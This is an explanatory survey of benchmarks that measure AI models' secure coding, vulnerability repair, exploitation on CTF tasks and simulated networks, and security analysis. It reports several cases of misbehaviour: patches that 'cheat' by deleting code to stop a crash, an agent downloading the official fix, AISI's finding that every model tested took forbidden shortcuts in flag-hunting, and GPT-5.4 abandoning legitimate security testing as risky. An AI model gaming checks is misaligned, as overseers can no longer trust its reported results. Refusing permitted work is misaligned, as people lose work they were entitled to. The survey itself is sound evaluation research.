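SecRepoBench's best scores belong to models from 2025. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, October 2026) is larger and tests newer models. It has three tasks built from each of 150 flaws in seven programming languages. In the smallest task, the agent fills in the function that contained the flaw. In another, it rewrites the whole file, and in the third, it rewrites a section of the project that averages about 4,100 lines.

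The researchers had planned to reuse existing security tests for many of the flaws, but their experts found that some of these tests checked the text of the source code instead of running it. An answer could therefore pass by including the right words in a comment. The experts rewrote the tests and made sure the new ones rejected the vulnerable code when the lines of the real repair were pasted in as comments.

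Five of the six agents wrote working code for about 90% of the 450 tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the best joint score, 25.1%, and GPT-5.6-Sol was just behind at 24.7%. These results suggest that getting the code to work is no longer the main obstacle, as it was for GPT-5 on its own. They don't show that agents have got worse since SecRepoBench, because the flaws are different, the researchers favoured difficult ones, and each task has an average of about seven security tests instead of a single crashing input. Wu and colleagues didn't rerun the SecRepoBench tasks, so the earlier scores still stand.

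The agents did best on memory safety, where 34% of the six agents' answers both worked and were secure. The necessary checks are close to the code that needs them, and a careful programmer adds them without being asked. The figure was below 1% for flaws that expose private information, where the right behaviour depends on a policy the specification never states, such as which fields an outsider may see. This is a realistic test of how agents handle a casual request, but a human developer given the same specification might not guess the policy either.

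Wu and colleagues also reran four of the agents with one extra sentence asking for secure code. GPT-5.6-Sol's joint score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, two others gained 16 to 17 points, and none of the three lost much functionality. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained one point and lost three points of functionality, which is closer to the RealSec-bench results. Agents that can compile and test their own work may be better able to follow a security instruction without breaking the program.

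Agents that had to write more of the project were less likely to produce working code, but no less likely to write secure code. The researchers suggest this may be because a gap in existing code leads agents to recreate what was there before. Experts who read 120 failed attempts found Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol reproducing the original project from memory, including its vulnerability. Memorised code could therefore lower scores on this benchmark, although the usual concern is that it inflates them. Some of Claude Fable 5's attempts also failed because of Anthropic's safety refusals.

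### Three checks on a patch

In a repair task, the model is given flawed code and has to fix it. A good patch stops the known attack, keeps the program working as it should, and removes the underlying cause.

The first two are fairly easy to automate with the input that triggered the flaw and the project's existing tests, but a patch can pass both and still be wrong. Suppose the login page from earlier breaks when someone types a name containing an apostrophe in a certain pattern. A patch that rejects all apostrophes stops the attack and passes the old tests, unless a test user has a name like O'Brien. A patch that blocks only the exact text of the known attack is worse, because slightly different text will still work.

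*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a real bug in the programming language PHP. Its range function, which lists the values between two endpoints, crashed on certain mixtures of data types. One plausible patch returns an error for such mixtures, which stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests. But the patch also rejects some mixtures that PHP is supposed to accept, such as a number with a digit written as text. The PHP developers' own repair keeps these working, and they added a test that checks this.

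When developers fix a flaw, they often add tests for the behaviour they want around it. Le and colleagues run these tests on a model's patch as a further check. This is the closest automatic substitute for asking the maintainers whether they would accept the patch. However, a sound patch can fail because a test requires a detail that the bug report didn't mention, so Le and colleagues treat the pass rate as a lower bound on quality.

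### Patches that only stop the crash

AutoPatchBench showed how widely results can differ depending on the check used. Meta (2025) released it as part of CyberSecEval 4, with 136 C and C++ flaws from ARVO. The company tested several models on the 113 simpler cases, using a basic program that gave the model the crash report and the functions named in it. If the patch didn't compile or the crash still happened, the program sent the error back to the model for another attempt.

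Each model stopped the crash in roughly 60% of cases. Meta then fuzzed each patched program for ten minutes and compared its internal state at runtime with that of the developers' repaired version. After these checks, the models' success rates fell to between 5% and 11%, with Gemini 1.5 Pro dropping from 61.1% to 5.3%.

The automatic comparison could in principle reject good patches that work differently from the developers', so security experts read 44 of Llama 4 Maverick's patches that had survived the fuzzing. They accepted five. The comparison had passed those five, but also seven that the experts rejected, so at least in this small sample it was too lenient and the true success rate was even lower than the published one. Hasnain, in *Introducing AutoPatchBench*, quotes Meta's description of some patches as "cheating", because the model had changed or deleted code to prevent the crash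 without fixing its cause.

SEC-bench, also from 2025, tests agents on triggering and repairing 200 flaws in C and C++ code. The best agent repaired 34%. According to Le and colleagues, the repair score depends only on whether the known input still causes a crash, and an agent may be able to find the official repair in the project's full change history, which the environment includes. The successor, *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), concentrates on finding bugs.

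Newer results put the crash-stopping figures from both benchmarks out of date. Le and colleagues tested three generations of Claude on 112 past bugs from 84 projects in C, C++, Go and Rust:

| Model | Known crash stopped | Existing tests pass | Developers' new tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

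On the 25 C and C++ bugs, the kind that AutoPatchBench and SEC-bench use, even Claude Sonnet 4 stopped 92% of the crashes, so a benchmark that checked only for crashes would have little left to measure. Running the projects' existing tests adds almost nothing, because nearly every patch passes them. The developers' new tests still distinguish the models, and about a third of Opus 4.7's crash-stopping patches fail them. Results on these tests also suggest that AutoPatchBench's figure of 5% to 11% is far too low for current models, but the bugs and the final check differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

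Small choices in the set-up can change these figures as much as a new model does. Telling Claude Sonnet 4 how to build and test each project raised the share of C and C++ crashes it stopped from 72% to 92%. Its pass rate on the developers' tests rose only from 28% to 36%, an increase of two bugs out of 25.

Other set-up problems produced scores that didn't reflect repair ability. In one run, an agent with web access downloaded the official fix. In another, an agent searched the project's history for an earlier version of the bug, as developers normally do, and found a change that effectively gave it the fix. Correct repairs could also be marked as failures. One agent repaired a flaw and added its own test, but the grader then couldn't insert the developers' test into the same file and recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected up to 32% of cases in a full run before the researchers changed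 the grader.

### Repair with and without the test results

Crashes in C programs are a small part of the repair work companies need. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) covers Go, JavaScript and Python, where flaws more often involve permissions, web pages or file access. The researchers collected 1,000 CVEs and cut each official fix down to the lines that mattered for security. They allowed two hours to reproduce each flaw, and could build a working environment and a security test for only 230.

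The best system, SWE-Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, repaired 53 of the 230 vulnerabilities (23%) when told which function was vulnerable. Gemini alone repaired 52, at about a fiftieth of the cost. When agents had to find the vulnerable function themselves, the best one repaired 43.

The systems succeeded much less often when the repair was larger. Their average success rate was 32.5% for flaws that the developers had fixed by changing up to five lines, and 7.7% for those that took more than 20. No system repaired any of the seven flaws whose official patch involved more than two files.

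Showing a model its test results produced by far the biggest gain. Gemini's total rose from 52 to 122 after up to five rounds of feedback, and to 134 after ten. However, the feedback came from the same tests that decided the score. A company that can reproduce an attack could give a model similar feedback, but it would need another way to check whether the patch did more than pass the test.

PatchEval's 23% is probably out of date too. Many of its security tests come from the developers' own fixes, so the nearest comparison is with the last column of the table above, where Opus 4.7 reached 60.7%. The two sets of bugs differ, though, and rerunning PatchEval would show whether its figure still holds. The harness, rather than the models, may have caused some of the old failures. DeepSeek-R1 repaired 44 flaws on its own but only six inside Claude Code, where 218 attempts ran out of time. Wei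 and colleagues suspected that the harness suited other models better. Le and colleagues later found that Claude Code was making background calls to a second model, and that each command stalled for two minutes if the operator hadn't connected that model. A similar problem might have caused DeepSeek-R1's timeouts.

### A competition for autonomous repair

The AI Cyber Challenge tested repair on a larger scale. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025 for systems that find and fix flaws without human help. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's design, based on the teams' code and the organisers' records. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final in August 2025, when their systems ran unaided for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 to spend on computing and $50,000 on language models.

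The scored part of the final had 48 challenges from 24 open-source projects in C and Java, with 63 known vulnerabilities. The organisers wrote most of the vulnerabilities themselves, modelling them on old flaws, so that no language model could have seen the repairs in training. A flaw could be anywhere in the code base in a third of the challenges and was in a recent change in the rest.

A patch earned three to six points, while an input that triggered a flaw earned one or two, because a patch saves developers more work. In the semifinal, a system got credit for a patch only if it had also triggered the flaw, which disadvantaged systems that were good at repair but poor at finding bugs. The final dropped that rule and ran every patch against the triggering inputs from all seven teams. This is a much better check than a single input, since a patch that blocks one form of an attack may well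 fail against another team's version. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on a repair system, the organisers also inspected the patches by hand afterwards, so passing the tests wasn't enough.

Team Atlanta won, ahead of Trail of Bits and Theori. The winning system used eight repair agents with different strategies, on the principle that any method that solves something new is worth including. The benchmarks offer some support for this approach. On PatchEval, the best single system repaired 53 flaws, but 98 were repaired by at least one system. A team that combines several agents also needs a reliable way to choose between their patches.

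The final ranking also rewarded finding flaws, reviewing other tools' warnings and working fast, so it doesn't measure repair alone. It penalized mistakes fairly lightly. A system that was right only half the time on a challenge lost just 6% of its points there. Volunteers who maintain an open-source project might be less tolerant if half the patches they received were wrong.

### Defensive work with a programmer's test

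The main reason to count repair as defence is that it reduces the work left to maintainers. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, write that OSS-Fuzz has reported tens of thousands of bugs since 2016, but that each bug adds to maintainers' workload and doesn't improve security until someone fixes it. As AI makes bugs easier to find, the shortage of people to write and check repairs could get worse.

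Yet a grader can check a repair without any test specific to defence. It runs the program on hostile input and then on ordinary input, as it does for newly written code, and the hostile input is often the same file that would count as a success in a test of attack. In CyberBench, the evaluation company Vals AI uses the ARVO bugs to test both attack and repair, requiring agents to trigger a flaw and then fix it. BountyBench and Sec-ACE also include repair alongside other security tasks. Vals AI notes that most CyberBench tasks involve memory errors and similar crashes, and that the benchmark leaves out areas such as identity systems, malware analysis and network intrusion. An agent could repair all of these flaws without reading a log or determining whether someone had already used them to break in.

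## Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, from puzzles to simulated networks

An exploit is easier to grade than a patch because it has to work only once and usually leaves clear evidence, such as a crash, a stolen string or a login that should have failed. Researchers have used this to build tests ranging from puzzles a good team can solve in a few minutes to networks that would occupy a human expert for days.

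### Puzzles from competitions

The first widely used benchmarks reuse challenges from capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions, because the organisers have already written the tasks, hidden the flags and watched people solve them. InterCode-CTF, from 2023, has 100 tasks from picoCTF, a competition for secondary school students. NYU CTF Bench, from 2024, has 200 from CSAW, a student competition run by New York University. Cybench, also from 2024, has 40 from four recent competitions that attract professional teams. All three test similar skills, including breaking weak encryption, attacking web pages, recovering evidence from files and working out what a compiled program does without its source code.

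To turn a challenge into a benchmark task, researchers put its files in a container and run any live server it needs in a second container. The agent works from a command line, and the harness compares the string the agent submits with the stored flag. Old challenges can stop working when the software around them changes, so Cybench also checked each task against a known solution.

When a benchmark borrows puzzles from competitions, the solutions can end up in a model's training data, because players publish explanations of how they solved each challenge, often with the flag included. Cybench uses recent competitions to reduce this risk, but a task that is too recent for one model to have seen may be in the training data of the next.

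Competitions also provide a measure of difficulty. Cybench grades each task by its first-solve time, which is how long the fastest team took to submit the flag. These times range from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. When the benchmark was released, no model working without hints solved a task with a first-solve time longer than 11 minutes.

First-solve times are a rough guide to how much work a task takes. They come from the best team in the field, which may have several specialists working together, and the clock keeps running while the team works on other challenges. A three-hour time could mean three hours of hard work, or 20 minutes of work on a task that no team started until later.

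The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead grades its own tasks by how long one expert would need. It timed experts on over a third of them and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It uses each model's successes and failures to calculate a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, the institute estimated that the best models' time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

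The next two models AISI tested, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded that trend by so much that the method stopped working well. A time horizon is the task length at which success drops below the chosen rate, and for these models it hardly dropped. Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt, within a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which AISI describes as relatively low. Without the token limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. The longest task takes about 12 hours, so the results put no firm upper limit on what the models could do with longer ones.

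The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that AISI also found that every model it tested for cheating sometimes took forbidden shortcuts in flag-hunting tasks. A captured flag therefore doesn't prove that the model has the skill the task was meant to test.

### Real flaws as repeatable tasks

CTF puzzles are designed to be solved, and usually contain one flaw and no irrelevant code. Real software is larger and messier, and its flaws are accidental. Using a real flaw in a benchmark requires recreating the conditions in which it can be exploited and finding a way to detect a successful attack.

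CVE-Bench reproduces 40 critical flaws in web applications by hand. A CVE record describes a flaw and lists the affected versions but doesn't include a working copy of the application, so the researchers have to install the right version with its database and settings, then confirm that the flaw can be exploited there. An attack counts if it causes any of eight outcomes the grader checks for, including a changed database and an unresponsive website. The agent gets a short description of the flaw in the one-day setting and no description in the zero-day setting.

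The best agent in the original study exploited 13% of the flaws. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later system called AXE reached 30%. Both figures come from models that are no longer current, and because there are only 40 tasks, each extra success adds 2.5 percentage points.

*CyberGym* is much larger, with 1,507 flaws from 188 open-source projects, because Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) automated most of its construction. They started from the records of OSS-Fuzz, the Google service whose bugs also supply many of the repair benchmarks. OSS-Fuzz keeps the input that caused each crash and detects when that input no longer crashes the program. The researchers took the changes that developers had made in the day before that detection and repeatedly halved the list until they found the one that stopped the crash. They then built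 the program as it was before and after that change.

GPT-4.1 turned the developers' note on each repair into a description of the flaw. The researchers discarded cases where the note was too vague or covered several repairs. They also reran the original input on the versions before and after the repair to confirm that only the earlier one crashed. They checked 300 of the automatic decisions about the notes by hand and found 96% precision.

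In the main task, the agent receives the description, the old source code and a running copy of the program. It must produce an input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one, and it can test inputs before choosing one. Wang and colleagues cite research that found human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report.

The benchmark also has easier and harder versions of the task. In the easier versions, the agent receives the exact location of the crash or the patch that fixes it. Giving it the patch simulates an attacker who studies a security update before everyone has installed it. In the harder version, the agent receives only the code, with no description, and looks for flaws as a researcher would.

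The scoring rule doesn't suit this last setting well. If an agent finds a different, unknown flaw, its input will probably crash the repaired version too, and the benchmark will record a failure. Even when agents had a description to work from, some of their "failed" inputs revealed 10 previously unknown flaws, and others revealed 17 incomplete repairs. Agents allowed to search 431 projects freely found another 25 unknown flaws. A CyberGym score therefore measures how well an agent reproduces one particular flaw, and it can understate how many flaws the agent would find.

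A CyberGym score can also overstate how dangerous an agent is, because the benchmark requires only a crash. An attacker usually wants more, such as control of the program or the data behind it. CyberGym covers mainly memory errors in C and C++ and, like SecRepoBench, leaves out flaws that never cause a crash.

Its successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), requires an agent to find a flaw, write an input that triggers it and then patch the program, all in one task. The patching stage begins only if the input triggers a flaw. The benchmark has 920 flaws from 139 projects. Agents were good at writing patches but much less reliable at finding and triggering flaws. The size of the programs helps explain the difference. The median project has about 613,000 lines of code, and the median official patch changes seven lines.

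For *CyberGym-E2E*, an AI agent assembled the functional tests for about 800 candidate tasks. Human experts then rejected 26% of them, in some cases because the tests covered little of the vulnerable code.

### False alarms

Every task in CVE-Bench and CyberGym contains a flaw. The grader ignores wrong guesses and counts only a working attack, so an agent can suspect every line of code and lose only time. When a company asks a model to check its software, however, most of the code is safe, and a person has to investigate each warning.

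Dahiya and colleagues measured false alarms in a May 2026 study. They gave models 150 functions in C, Java and Python, 78 vulnerable and 72 safe, and asked whether each was vulnerable. For the vulnerable functions, an answer counted as correct only if it also named the right CWE type.

| Model | Vulnerable functions identified (of 78) | Safe functions flagged (of 72) |
|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel Defense-LLM | 66 | 7 |
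| Codex 5.3 | 64 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 33 |

The general-purpose models flagged 15% to 46% of the safe functions as vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the largest number of vulnerable functions, but it also labelled more than two thirds of all the functions as vulnerable.

In practice, these rates would produce a larger share of false warnings than in the test, where half of the functions are vulnerable. Suppose that 10 functions out of 1,000 in a company's software have a flaw. At the rates above, Codex 5.3 would flag about 8 of the 10, along with about 151 safe functions, so roughly 5% of its warnings would be right. For SuperIntel Defense-LLM, the most precise model in the study, about 8% would be right.

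Some of the errors may be due to the test format, because the models were given each function without the surrounding code that might make it safe. An agent that can search the repository and try to trigger a suspected flaw should be able to dismiss many false alarms by itself.

The same study tested agents on five web applications with 118 known flaws between them. The applications imitate services such as an online shop and a bank, and the agents had user accounts but no source code. Dahiya and colleagues ran Claude Code in four ways:

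| Set-up | Flaws found (of 118) |
|---|---|
| Plain instruction to look for flaws | 17 |
| With browser automation and a tool for replaying web requests | 36 |
| Same tools, with a separate agent and written procedure for each type of flaw | 83 |
| Written procedures, with fixed program logic confirming each finding | 68 |

The first row works out to 14%, although the paper's abstract gives 4% to 8%. Even 14% is low for applications whose flaws a human tester had confirmed by hand.

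The written procedures made the biggest difference. For example, an agent checks whether one customer can see another's orders by logging in as two users and comparing what each receives. Without a procedure, the agents tested pages haphazardly and lost track of which user they were logged in as. But the procedures didn't eliminate false positives. When Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Claude in the third set-up, it reported 48 real flaws and 45 false ones. In the fourth set-up, the model no longer makes the final decision. The paper describes that step as unable to produce false positives, but elsewhere gives a false-positive rate of under 20%.

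Dahiya and colleagues conclude that security needs specialised models because general models raise too many false alarms and refuse too much legitimate work. GPT-5.4 stopped partway through two or three of every five runs because it treated the testing as a security risk. They also argue that public training data contains successful attacks but few of the failed attempts that preceded them, so models don't learn to recognise a failing approach.

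The researchers' own company, SuperIntel, makes the specialised models in the study, including the one at the top of the first table. That model raised the fewest false alarms, which is evidence in its favour, but the web application results support the argument for specialised models less well. Claude, a general model, found 83 flaws once it had good procedures, and the paper reports that the fourth set-up confirmed about as many flaws with Claude as with SuperIntel's models. These results seem to support better procedures instead. SuperIntel also generated some of its training examples from "benchmark targets", so its models may have practised on applications like these.

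### Simulated company networks

Breaking into a company usually takes more than one flaw. An intruder has to find out which machines exist, move from one to another, collect passwords and recover from dead ends. A cyber range tests these skills on a simulated network. In his talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025), Mahmoud Ghanem explains that AISI began by adapting public CTF puzzles but found them too simple and unrealistic for advanced models. The puzzles also represented defensive monitoring poorly.

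One of AISI's first ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The institute counts completed steps to measure how far a failed attempt got. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, so its seven unsuccessful attempts averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

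Mythos Preview failed on the other range, Cooling Tower, which involves operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is little evidence of how well it could attack industrial ones. A newer version of the model later completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

Both ranges were easy targets in some respects. The attacker started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off alerts carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but that the tests couldn't show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

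AISI built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps to be harder than the earlier ranges. It simulates a company that does commercially sensitive research. Experts reviewed the security of its design, and it has automated controls of the kind a careful company would install. The most important change is that the network has no intentionally planted route for the attacker, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The designers of the earlier ranges had left a weak path for the attacker to find.

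Unlike a puzzle, a range like this might be impossible to solve. If every model had failed, AISI couldn't have told whether the models lacked the skill or the range was unsolvable. In December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it.

| Range | Model | Completed attempts that solved the range |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
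| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts, the gap of three successes between the two versions of Mythos Preview could easily be chance. Chance does not explain the Zero Energy results, where GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and both Astra models succeeded in every attempt they completed. (An infrastructure fault cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt short.) AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

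The newer Astra model was also faster and cheaper. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that its median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refer to the fastest attempt. Some coverage contrasted that time with the five months AISI had spent building the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it. Nobody has published a time for human attackers on Zero Energy.

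Three conditions limit what the result means for a real company. First, the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use, where safeguards apply. Disabling safeguards is still the right choice for measuring ability, because a refusal would hide what a model can do.

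The network also had no security team watching for signs of an intruder or shutting down the accounts the intruder had taken over, though its automated controls could block an action. The median solution time was over 15 hours, so an attentive team would have had most of a day to notice something. It is unknown whether the team would have noticed, since the models had no reason to hide.

Finally, AISI misconfigured the range, which gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the designers had intended. The models had no passwords, but Thesis9 reports that AISI regards them as having effectively started with an attacker's foothold inside the network. The two earlier ranges also started from inside the network, so this doesn't make Zero Energy easier than they were. However, the result is evidence about moving through a well-secured network, not about breaking into one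 from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

The range is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. An attacker therefore has fewer ways in, since there are no employees to trick, for example, but also has less to search through.

Even with these limits, the models formed theories about how the network might be vulnerable, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools when the existing ones weren't enough. AISI hadn't seen this on its ranges before. Nobody had planted known weaknesses in this network, so a model that could only recognise such weaknesses would have had much less to work with.

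### Old benchmarks near their limit

Most public attack benchmarks can no longer distinguish between the best models, a problem known as saturation. When Cybench appeared in 2024, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of its tasks without hints. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was solving every Cybench task that Anthropic gave it.

Scores on CyberGym rose almost as quickly. In June 2025, the best combination of model and harness reproduced about 12% of the benchmark's vulnerabilities. A revised version of the paper by Wang and colleagues reports 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 22.0% for GPT-5, which scored 7.7% without extended reasoning. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 83% for Mythos Preview. These results used different harnesses and budgets, so better set-ups may explain some of the rise, but they can't alone explain such a large increase in under a year.

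Stanford's 2026 AI Index warned that tests designed to last for years were becoming saturated in months, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. David Slater, whose company Armadin sells automated security testing, told Axios that Armadin's agents had passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that the company considered those benchmarks useless by late 2025. Slater has a commercial interest in making this claim, but the scores above also suggest that the benchmarks are becoming saturated.

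One remedy is to rebuild a benchmark from newer vulnerabilities. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version made from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Memory could account for some of the gap, since the older vulnerabilities had been public for longer and were more likely to be in the training data. The newer ones might also just be harder. OpenAI adopted the new version because the old one had stopped distinguishing between models, and a score of 39% leaves room for better models to score higher. The same model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym.

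Other testers look for flaws that nobody has reported yet. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, has a benchmark called FrontierCyber that sets security goals on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the Easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also solved 30% of the Medium challenges and 39% of the Hard ones, but neither model solved any Elite challenges. Its higher score on Hard than on Medium suggests that people find it difficult to predict which tasks a model will struggle with.

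Keeping the tasks private is another way to prevent memorisation. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* ranks models on 100 unpublished web applications and interfaces. Agents get no source code or hints. Each task has four stages, from the first break to the complete attack, and an agent has to prove all four to get credit for the task. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 22 tasks out of 100, one ahead of Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Including partial success on other tasks, Claude Opus 5 completed 178 of the 400 stages.

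The best model in the web application ranking failed 78 of the applications, while another model took over a whole network in all 12 of its attempts. Part of the reason for this gap is that the ranking doesn't include GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable models. Another part is effort, since running Claude Opus 5 on all 100 tasks cost $923, or about $9 each, while the median solution to Zero Energy cost $168. The models in the ranking spent less than half an hour on a typical task, and an agent given a day might solve some of the unsolved ones.

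BB Arena also sells environments for training AI on this kind of work, so it benefits if the tasks look difficult, although it publishes the cost and number of stages behind each score. Its ranking leaves out 11 of the 31 configurations it tested because safety refusals stopped each of them in more than 10 tasks, so a model more capable than the leader may be among those excluded.

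## Questions about threat reports, malware and security knowledge

A grader can confirm that an exploit worked by observing its effects, but can't check an analyst's conclusion, such as that a file steals passwords, in the same way. The simplest solution is to ask questions about security in general or about a particular document, and grade the responses against an answer key written in advance.

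### Exams in general security knowledge

For *CyberMetric* (2024), Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write multiple-choice questions from security standards, research papers and books. The largest set has 10,000 questions with four options each, and smaller sets have 80, 500 and 2,000. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of AI benchmarks, reports that experts spent more than 200 hours checking the questions. Spread evenly over the largest set, that is a little over a minute per question.

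Thirty people took the 80-question version without looking anything up. The best of the 25 models in the study beat them, though highly experienced experts did better than small models such as Llama 3 8B.

SecBench also tests broad security knowledge. Analysts need this knowledge too, but answering the questions doesn't require the model to examine anything that happened on a real network.

### Threat descriptions and standard labels

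CTIBench, from the Rochester Institute of Technology, is closer to an analyst's work. It covers threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, their methods and the flaws they use. *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, a review of benchmarks by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, describes CTIBench's five tasks.

One task is a set of multiple-choice questions about threat intelligence. In another, the model reads the description of a CVE and names the CWE type behind it. For a shop's login form that passes typed text into a database command, the right answer is CWE-89 (SQL injection), and a closely related type counts as wrong.

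The model also has to estimate a flaw's severity on CVSS, the industry's standard 0-to-10 scale. It fills in the components of the score, such as whether an attacker needs an account, and the grader measures how far the resulting score is from the official one. In the two remaining tasks, the model works from descriptions of attacks. One task is to list the techniques involved, using MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, and the other is to name the group or malware family responsible.

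Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, ran all three benchmarks on the same models. The table gives some of their results in percent, averaged over five runs. The "newer CVEs" column gives results from an extra test that repeats the CWE task with records from 2024 and 2025. Foundation-Sec is a small model that Cisco, the researchers' employer, trained for security work.

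| Model | CyberMetric | SecBench | CTIBench questions | CTIBench CVE to CWE | Newer CVEs to CWE | CTIBench techniques (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.1 | 88.8 | 81.9 | 72.8 | 70.1 | 57.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.7 | 87.2 | 76.0 | 73.0 | 68.2 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 | 83.5 | 64.9 | 54.2 | 46.4 | 40.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.1 | 74.9 | 60.7 | 53.1 | 47.3 | 13.2 |
| Foundation-Sec 8B Reasoning | 84.3 | 72.5 | 69.1 | 75.3 | 70.4 | 49.1 |

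None of these models is current, but CyberMetric was already close to saturation. Qwen3 8B, which is small enough to run on a good desktop computer, scored within four points of GPT-5. CTIBench separates the two models much better.

The newer CVEs help test whether models had memorised the answers. Scores on them were three to eight points lower, so memory may have helped a little on the older ones, or the newer records may be harder. Either way, most of the models' ability carried over to flaws they were unlikely to have seen. Foundation-Sec probably did well on this task because its training included questions about CVEs and CWEs.

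GPT-5's lower score on attack techniques is weaker evidence, because that task has only 60 items. SentinelLABS points out that the models' errors on severity in the original study were systematic, not just random. A company that used the models' severity estimates to decide which flaws to repair first could keep making the same kind of mistake, and asking the model several times wouldn't help much.

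### From a malware report to a question

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), built by researchers at Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, tests models on longer, messier material. It has one set of questions about malware (malicious software) and another about threat-intelligence reports.

The malware questions are based on reports from running harmful Windows programs in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer that records what a program does. Each report includes the processes the program started, the files it wrote and the network addresses it contacted. Many reports approached or exceeded 128,000 tokens, the most that several of the models could read at once. The programs included ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, and infostealers, which collect passwords and financial details.

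Llama 3.2 90B was then instructed to act as a veteran SOC analyst and write difficult interview questions about each report. A model discarded invalid questions, and human experts reviewed all the rest, editing where necessary. This produced 609 questions.

The other 588 questions come from 45 threat-intelligence reports by CrowdStrike and US government agencies. Some were written from a list of topics. For others, a model extracted chains of relationships from a report and wrote questions that required following the chain, to avoid questions that a model could answer by finding one sentence. A chain might link a group to the malware it uses and the flaw that malware exploits. Models received the reports as page images because some information is in charts and screenshots.

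Most questions in both sets have more than one correct option, and the model has to select all the correct options and no others, so guessing rarely works. Deason and colleagues calculate that choosing options at random would get 0.63% of the malware questions right and 1.7% of the others. Always picking a single option would raise the malware figure to 4.3%.

### One wrong option out of five

Suppose a sandbox report describes a program disguised as an invoice, and the question asks which of five things the program did:

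- A: set itself to start whenever the computer restarts
- B: contacted an outside server
- C: encrypted the user's documents
- D: switched off the antivirus software
- E: recorded what the user typed

The correct answer is A, B and D. A model that answers A, B, D and E has judged four of the five options correctly, but it scores zero under exact matching, the same as a model that selects only C.

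If a model judged each option correctly 80% of the time and its errors were independent, it would therefore get all five right only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). With nine options, the figure would be 13%.

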